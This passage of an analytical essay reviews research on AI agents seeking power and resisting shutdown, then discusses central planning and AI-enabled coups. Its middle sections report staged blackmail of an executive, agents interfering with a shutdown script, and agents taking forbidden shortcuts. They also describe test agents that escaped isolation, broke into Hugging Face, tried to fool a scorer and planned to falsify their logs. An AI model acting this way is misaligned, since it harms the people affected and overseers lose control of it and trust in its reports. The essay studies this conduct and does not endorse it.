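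The models' reasons were also mixed. On the command-line tasks, 39 per cent of the non-compliant responses called the order suspicious, but few of those models had used the check. On the developers' recordings, 26 per cent put the task first. In another 19 per cent, the model agreed to stop but then chose the action for postponing, which looks like a simple mistake. About half of the non-compliant responses on the software bugs gave no reason.

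Some cases fit the theory. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, confirmed that a shutdown order was genuine and still postponed it because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". On the developers' recordings, 61 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after the check had confirmed the order. These made up a little under 1 per cent of all tests on those recordings. Thorstad points out that such resistance would threaten humanity only if an agent regarded disempowering people as necessary for avoiding shutdown. Kimi K3's stated reason for the delay was only that its finished work had not been submitted.

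If agents valued their own survival, a threat to terminate them should make them seek more power. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested this by putting seven somewhat older models in charge of a simulated company computer. Each run had ten maintenance tasks in a row, for a total of 2,800 tasks across all runs. In half the runs, the agent received a warning that it would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70 per cent of the tests. An AI judge then looked for actions that went beyond the task, such as an agent giving itself permanent access.

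| Condition | Tasks that the judge flagged as power-seeking |
|---|---|
| No threat, no mention of review | 2.00% |
| Threat of termination only | 1.00% |
| Notice that people would review the work | 2.14% |
| Both | 2.14% |

The differences are too small to mean much, but they show no sign that the threat made the agents take more power. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, did respond to the threat, trying to survive by doing its job better. When its pass rate was 69 per cent, it went back to repair tasks it had failed earlier and said openly that it was doing so.

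Human reviewers rejected 11 of the judge's 51 positive findings. The corrected rates ranged from zero to 5.6 per cent, with Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. Much of the behaviour the judge flagged in Gemini was confusion. The model could see a list of later tasks and began working on them as though they had been assigned, guessing from their names what they involved. When Azarm and colleagues explicitly told one model to seek power, the judge flagged all 40 runs, so the low rates don't come from the judge missing obvious cases.

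The measured rates of power-seeking depend on what Azarm and colleagues chose to count. During the runs, a security alert told the agents to abandon their task and gave the correct code. Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of these alerts, reasoning that an intruder could have copied the code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 per cent of runs. Azarm and colleagues recorded this separately as resistance to a change of goal. Counting it as power-seeking would have made the overall rate very different, although the reasons the models gave were mostly doubts about who had sent the alert.

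### When the rules stand in the way

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) comes closest to testing whether models take control because it helps them reach a goal. In one of its seven tasks, an agent has to keep an online service running on too small a budget. It can use less computing power and ask for more money, or it can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Its position is much like that of the steel ministry that needs the railways. Other tasks tempt the agent to use an account that isn't its own, or to disable controls that would end its session.

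Ten models did each task three times in each of eight versions. They took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 per cent), though the rate varied a good deal between versions.

| Version | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, approved route open | 1.9% |
| The same, with success described as critical | 1.9% |
| Rules on the shortcut left vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1% |
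| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved route blocked | 17.6% |

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that blocking the approved route raised the rate at which agents took the shortcut about ninefold, while raising the stakes made no difference. This suggests that the models were not acting out a drama about a desperate AI, since higher stakes should then have made the shortcut more common. In nearly nine out of ten of the cases the researchers confirmed on review, the agent had tried the approved route before it took the shortcut.

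The fall from 8.1 to 0.5 per cent is the clearest evidence that usefulness matters, but the agent had permission in both versions. An assistant that uses a permitted tool when it helps is behaving properly, so the comparison doesn't explain why a model breaks a rule. The runs with the blocked route are more informative about rule-breaking, because the agent had to break the rule or fail. In 82 per cent of those runs, the models still didn't take the shortcut. Faced with the same budget shortfall, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out afterwards, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

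Two Gemini models produced 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 produced none. Such differences count against the broad form of instrumental convergence, under which most capable agents would behave alike. Small changes to the job also mattered. The Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated the blocked version. Giving the models an approved way to report that the job was stuck cut this to 4, and so did reminding them of the policy. The housing ministry that was behind on its 100,000 houses could likewise stay within its powers if somebody allowed it to miss the target.

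### The staged scenarios of 2025

The best-known experiments produced far higher rates, but in much more artificial set-ups. Anthropic's "Agentic Misalignment" (Lynch et al., 2025) tested 16 models separately, letting each read and send email at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. No model tried blackmail in a control version where nobody planned to replace it and the company's goals matched its own.

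The control makes plain error unlikely, since the models reacted to the threat or to the conflict of goals, but it doesn't show that they cared about surviving. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) objects that the scenario left the model no way to preserve its goal except harmful action, so the models may have been solving a puzzle. Some also reasoned about the company's interests instead of their own. A model could also easily recognise the scenario as made up, since it combines a planned replacement, a secret affair and a deadline on the same afternoon. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of runs where it wrote that it thought the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of runs where it wrote that it was probably in a test.

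That last result is worrying if it means models behave better when they suspect a test. It could also mean a model already inclined to blackmail was less likely to question the story. Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use at the time, according to the part of its text reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026).

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, ran a much simpler test. They gave models a series of basic maths problems. Partway through, the models received a warning that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it kept answering problems, which it could do only by interfering with the script. In some versions of the test, one model resisted in up to 97 per cent of runs.

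Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that ambiguous instructions caused the interference. The models had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which mattered more. When the researchers added that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested complied. Schlatter and colleagues responded with further versions of the experiment, in which some models still interfered despite an explicit instruction not to. Ambiguity therefore seems to explain much of the interference, but perhaps not all of it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that the results for most of the models Palisade tested could just as well count as evidence against widespread resistance.

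In "Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer" (2025), Yufei He and colleagues compared models such as OpenAI's o1, which had learned largely by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, with models trained mainly on people's ratings. They expected the first kind to pursue more instrumental goals, and reported cases in which a model asked to make money set about copying itself. If the first kind does pursue more of these goals, that supports Byrnes's expectation that training on results makes AI more ruthless. But AIs in fiction often copy themselves, so one written plan to do so can't show whether the model worked it out or remembered it. In the earlier MACHIAVELLI benchmark (2023), agents trained to score well in text-based adventure games tended to seek power and harm other characters, which the games often rewarded.

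### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit known software flaws. It meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but some of them found a way to exchange messages, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the agents were running with reduced safeguards and that most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

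OpenAI let outside researchers read the agents' messages and reasoning. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The report found that about 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

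The designers of the test estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its programs can't be broken into through the flaw the agent has to use. Agents stuck with these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out the answers that would earn a pass. They didn't submit them, because they had read a paper about the test and concluded that a second check would look at how they got the answers. They then spent days trying to fool that check. METR believes OpenAI never ran one, in which case the agents could have passed immediately.

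These agents behaved similarly to Bostrom's paperclip AI, which keeps gathering equipment to remove a last small doubt about how many paperclips it has made. They could already get what they wanted, but they kept seeking more control because they weren't sure they could. Their mistake about the scoring doesn't explain away this behaviour, since an agent can choose sensible means based on a false belief.

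### What the agents wanted

METR judged that the models took part in the attack mainly to learn how the scorer, the program that would mark their work, operated. Early reports had described the attack as a search for answers. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the models were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for material that would let them pass the test. METR had an AI model sort the apparent reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and one agent could have several reasons.

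| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program that the agent had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

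The two accounts are closer than they sound, because most agents wanted both things. METR didn't check the sorting closely, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the sorting, was one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents' written reasoning is probably fairly honest, though. Many agents planned to falsify the record of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contain small tests of doing so, but the agents showed no interest in disguising their reasoning. They seem to have thought the scorer wouldn't read it.

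The third row is closest to what Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind. Credentials and servers are useful for many purposes, and METR found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them, but aimed to find something valuable and share it. Unlike the agent in the three-doors example, which has a particular room as its goal, these agents were collecting options before it was clear which ones they would need.

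The agents did not put much value on their own survival. They repeatedly volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, or end their run, so that the others could learn something. One agent with most of its budget left hesitated, but after the others pressured it, it concluded that its prospects were already poor and that sacrifice was "rational". An agent whose final goal was to pass its own test would have no reason to help strangers once it had failed. Either these agents cared to some degree about the group's success, or they were following a habit of cooperation. One researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to work with other agents in some situations.

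This evidence supports the pursuit claim more strongly than any of the experiments do. The instructions said that only the specified flaw would count, and many agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task. Of the 533 agents already active on the message board, more than 90 per cent joined in anyway. Misreading the instructions can't explain that, though obedience may explain some of it, since agents also took orders from one another. A few held back, and one refused because it considered the activity malicious.

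It is less clear whether the power was useful. By pooling their work, the agents achieved things that METR doubts any of them could have done alone. But by the time the attack wound down, they had found nothing at Hugging Face that helped them fool the scorer.

The agents gained access to a company's private data and servers without its consent, which fits the domination claim on a small scale. One agent noticed that a key it had obtained could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, and decided not to use it because of the ethical risk. For Pettit, an agent with unchecked power to interfere with people dominates them even if it doesn't use that power. This agent had also noticed its power and reasoned about it, which partly meets Pettit's requirement of awareness.

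Control did not end up concentrated in a few agents. One agent acted as chief coordinator for a while and issued about a fifth of all assignments on 9 July, but its share fell to about a twentieth two days later as others took over parts of the work. Most of the leading coordinators stopped running early on 12 July, probably because something outside the group ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. Some of the agents that lost access waited, and one told the others that a credential no longer worked. OpenAI reports that agents broke into more of its systems over the following days. METR did not investigate those break-ins.

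The incident is better evidence about spontaneous behaviour than the blackmail experiment, because nobody scripted a scenario for these agents. But the conditions were still far from ordinary use. The agents had been told to break into software, some could run for days, and many had a task they could not complete honestly, the condition under which Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues saw the most rule-breaking. An office assistant with an approved way to do its task that works, and somewhere to report problems, might never behave like this.

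An agent might also have a job that lasts much longer. The agents at Hugging Face sought access for a test that would soon end, and had little reason to keep it afterwards. An agent that runs a company's computers for a year could find new uses for every permission it picks up, just as the steel ministry keeps finding uses for the railways. Azarm and colleagues, whose runs covered only ten short tasks, suggest following agents for days or weeks to see whether small gains in access add up to something larger.

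## Whether AI removes the limits on central planners

Human planners could use AI agents to gather power for their own purposes. Two things have always limited such planners. They don't know enough to plan everything, and they need many people to carry out their decisions. A steel ministry, for example, might not know which mine has a spare pump. If it forbids workers to change jobs, the rule has no effect unless managers report those who leave and police bring them back.

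### Prices without a market

Economists have argued about the limits of planners' knowledge for a century. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises argued in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* that a socialist economy can't calculate rationally. Suppose a ministry can build a bridge with 100 tonnes of steel, or with 60 tonnes of steel and a large amount of concrete. To know which is cheaper, it needs prices for steel and concrete. People in Mises's socialist economy can still buy consumer goods with money, but the state owns all the steel and concrete, so nobody trades them and they have no genuine prices.

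Other economists had shown that a socialist state could in principle find the right prices by solving a system of equations. Hayek and Lionel Robbins objected that nobody could solve thousands of equations in practice. In 1936 the Polish economist Oskar Lange answered that planners didn't need to solve them, because a planning board could announce any set of prices, then raise the price of whatever ran short and lower the price of whatever piled up.

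Suppose that at a price of p, factories order 100 − 2p tonnes of steel and mills offer 10 + p. If the board first sets the price at 20, factories want 60 tonnes and mills offer 30, so it raises the price. At 35, factories want only 30 tonnes and mills offer 45, so it lowers the price. At 30, both amounts are 40 tonnes, and the board has found the price that matches supply to demand without knowing either formula.

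In 1967 Lange wrote that computers had made even this unnecessary, since they could solve the equations in less than a second. He called the market a computing device from before the electronic age. He accepted that some economies might be too complex for any computer, and he expected shops to go on selling consumer goods as usual. He thought computers also had a political advantage. When a real market searches for the right price, every change makes somebody poorer, which may provoke "conservative resistance", while a computer can try thousands of prices before anyone loses anything.

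For long-term investment, Lange wanted planners to choose an objective, such as the largest possible rise in national income, and use a computer to calculate prices from it. He didn't explain who should choose the objective, and Hayek's political argument starts from that question.

### What the person on the spot knows

Faster computers don't help central planners if nobody can supply the data they need. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that much of the knowledge an economy runs on never exists in one place. For example, a shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is idle and who could make better use of it. Such facts change daily, and they are lost when officials compile statistics, because officials must group together things that differ in location and condition.

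Prices let people use this knowledge without collecting it. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive and thousands of manufacturers use less of it, though few of them know why. Hayek concluded that decisions should stay with the people who know the local facts, and that they should learn what they need to know about everyone else from prices. Later writers put more weight on tacit knowledge, which people can use but can't easily put into words, such as a baker's sense of when dough is ready.

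Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) suggest in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI may weaken this argument in two ways. It can learn from sales records, sensors and recordings of skilled workers, turning local knowledge into data that a company can copy and send anywhere. It can also process far more of that data than any group of managers could.

Their model is about firms. It would apply, for example, to a headquarters and the managers of several cafés. Each manager decides how much effort to put into learning local tastes, and no contract can specify that effort in advance. Headquarters and the managers then divide the proceeds, and each party's share depends partly on what it could have earned without the others. A manager who owns her café and its ovens could carry on alone, so she gets a bigger share and has more reason to make the effort. If only she knows the local tastes, the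 ovens are useless to headquarters without her. Giving headquarters ownership would then weaken her incentives without strengthening its own, so the café does better if she owns it.

Once AI has recorded what a café manager knows, headquarters can own that knowledge along with the ovens. Central ownership then has an advantage because headquarters can coordinate the cafés. Suppose coordination makes a manager's extra effort λ times as valuable, and α is the fraction of the value that effort would have without coordination that she could get on her own. With two cafés, central ownership is certain to be better if λ is greater than 1 + 3α. If α is 0.2, this means coordination makes her extra effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.

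If there are N cafés and headquarters can keep track of only K of them, the condition becomes λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)). The table uses 100 cafés and the same α.

| Cafés that headquarters can keep track of | Value of λ above which central ownership is certain to be better |
|---|---|
| 20 | 6.0 |
| 50 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1.2 |

With greater processing power, a much smaller gain from coordination is therefore enough to ensure that central ownership is better. Central ownership might still be better when the gain is below these values, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

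### How far the model reaches

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of centralisation in American retail. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to give away samples. The four largest firms' share of retail sales rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. Most of this happened before modern AI, so it is stronger evidence that information technology in general favours centralisation than that AI will. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also warn that past trends may be a poor guide.

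Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also discuss several things that could keep decisions local. AI may keep making mistakes in rare situations with little data. Signals take time to travel, so a rover on Mars has to make some decisions for itself. Privacy and competition laws can stop a company from pooling data or buying its rivals, and people may want a human judge. But they expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy if AI keeps improving.

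In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb thinks AI could instead decentralise control. He points out that in many franchises the local routine is already in a manual, while headquarters has the hard-to-copy skills in marketing and supply. If AI copies those skills, a café owner may no longer need headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can happen, but they expect centralisation to prevail wherever coordination matters a lot. Goldfarb also expects AI to spread widely, as personal computers did, and doubts that we can learn much about socialism from a model of firms.

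Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect larger firms and more centralised decisions to go together. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2024) uses a different model and finds that advanced AI leads to larger but more decentralised firms, while basic AI leads to smaller and less decentralised ones. If that is right, a few companies could own most of the economy while leaving more decisions to their staff. The claim that AI concentrates control would then depend on whether those companies could take the decisions back.

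Goldfarb's doubt about socialism seems justified, because the model leaves out the conflict that makes planning dangerous. Its managers and headquarters choose the ownership arrangement together, and they all want a larger total to divide. Citizens often want different things. An AI that knew exactly how the tenants, border towns and pensioners ranked housing, arms and hospitals would still face the same voting cycle, and somebody would still have to decide between the groups.

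### Why rulers need other people

A planner who has made that decision needs people to carry it out, and they can refuse. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. A third official obeyed, but the resignations helped turn the public against Nixon, who left office the following August.

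Selectorate theory explains how much a ruler has to give people in return for support. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists define the selectorate as everyone with some say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition as the members of the selectorate whose support keeps the leader in office. The winning coalition may include millions of voters in a democracy but only a few hundred officers and officials in a dictatorship.

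Suppose a ruler has $1 billion a year to spend on staying in power. With a winning coalition of 1,000 people, the ruler can give each $1 million. With a coalition of ten million, each would get only $100, so roads and hospitals that everyone can use are a better way to keep their support. A small coalition is also cheap to keep loyal when it is drawn from a large selectorate. If a new ruler would choose 1,000 supporters from 100,000 candidates, a supporter who helps overthrow the current ruler has roughly a 1 per cent chance of a lasting place under the next one.

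Other political scientists have disputed the statistical evidence for the theory, partly because coalition size is hard to separate from democracy in general. The simpler idea that rulers need supporters is much harder to dispute. If machines did the supporters' work, a ruler might need ten technicians instead of 1,000 officers. The ruler would then have far fewer people to satisfy, although each technician might become harder to refuse. If AI could replace the technicians too, the ruler would no longer have to share anything to stay in power.

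### Replacing the people who could refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could make this possible even in established democracies. They consider AI that is better than top human experts at tasks such as military planning and hacking, and can also control robots. Three things would then make a coup easier:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
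- Somebody inside an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty, which those systems could pass on to the next generation they helped to build.
- A few people could have access to much more capable AI than anyone else.

A coup could happen in several ways. A head of state might insist that military robots put presidential orders above the law. Someone with much better hacking tools might take over robots the army already has, or the head of an AI company might secretly build a private force. A leader could also stay within the political system and use AI to watch opponents, win elections and find legal loopholes until few checks on their power remained.

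Many of these leaders need not want absolute power at first. Davidson and colleagues suggest that some might seek moderate power first, while others might act for an ideology or because they believed disaster would follow if they didn't. This matches Berlin's account of people who accept any sacrifice for a final goal. AI would let such a person act without persuading many others that the goal was worth the sacrifice.

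Developers can train an AI system to refuse illegal orders, so automation doesn't have to remove refusal. But copies of one system will tend to make the same decision. Suppose a coup needs ten army units and fails if at least two refuse to join. If each unit's commander independently has a 20 per cent chance of refusing, the coup fails about 62 per cent of the time. If copies of one AI model with the same chance of refusing run all ten units, and they all decide alike, the coup fails only 20 per cent of the time. If five such models run two units each and decide independently of one another, it fails about 67 per cent of the time.

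Real officers' decisions also depend on one another, because officers want to end up on the winning side. Coup plotters therefore try to make success look inevitable. Davidson and colleagues worry that if most officers relied on the same AI adviser, someone who controlled it could tell them all at the same time that the coup had already succeeded.

They therefore want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and to prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. They also want AI companies to prohibit help with coups in their systems' instructions and government contracts, let outsiders check the systems for secret loyalties, and secure them even against the companies' own executives. Legislatures and other independent bodies should also have access to advanced AI. A powerful leader might remove some of these safeguards, but removing others would require the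 agreement of people with reasons to resist.

Goldfarb points out that sharing access also gives more people the means to carry out cyberattacks or develop weapons. Rules are hard to write, too. In a constitutional crisis, a court and a president may give opposite orders, and Davidson and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what an AI system should do.

Another objection is that the plotters might not stay in charge. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who use AI to take over have to trust it, because they can't easily use other humans to control it at the same time. If its goals differ from theirs, they have made it easy for the AI to take power for itself. Davidson and colleagues accept that such a coup might succeed only temporarily. The behaviour of OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face gives some reason to doubt that a ruler could count on today's systems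 to be perfectly loyal. The risk of disloyalty might deter careful plotters, but it wouldn't protect citizens from plotters who ignore it.

### Less coercion or less resistance

Better information can sometimes replace compulsion. A housing ministry might conscript bricklayers because it doesn't know what pay would attract enough of them. If a reliable forecast shows that an 8 per cent pay rise would attract enough, the ministry can offer the rise and leave everyone free to refuse.

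Soviet officials in 1928 already knew that peasants would sell more grain at a higher price, but they didn't want to pay it. Better information would mainly have helped them find out who was hiding grain.

Suppose 20 households in a village of 100 are each hiding grain worth 30, and a search costs the state 8. Searching every house would cost 800 and recover only 600. If an AI system can identify the 20 households from their harvest and milling records, the searches would cost 160 and still recover 600. Once the villagers know they can be identified, they may hand over the grain without a search. In Pettit's terms, there would then be less interference, because an observer would see fewer raids and arrests, but more domination, because the villagers would have lost their last means of refusing a bad price.

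A planner with detailed predictions of everyone's preferences may also see less reason to ask people what they want, just as the robot in the off-switch game gains little by asking when it is nearly certain. The planner could be equally confident and still be wrong. Popper's warning about frightened citizens applies too, since people who know the state is watching may hide their views from the system that makes the predictions.

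Planners' dependence on other people has protected the public more than planners' ignorance has. Soviet planners knew too little to run farms well, but they could still take the grain because enough officials and police obeyed them. Indian farmers blocked cooperative farming because the government needed their votes and the support of their political allies. AI that improved forecasts but left voters, courts and officials able to refuse might give a planner fewer reasons to use force. AI that replaced the officials could be dangerous even if its forecasts were poor.

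Brynjolfsson and Hitzig likewise think the political effects of centralisation will depend mainly on whether people can hold those in power to account. An early warning of a strike lets a government raise pay or arrest the organisers. If the opposition has forecasts as good as the ministry's, it can show voters that a pay rise would have been enough. Voters can then replace the minister, provided the officials and machines enforcing the plan will obey the winner of the election.
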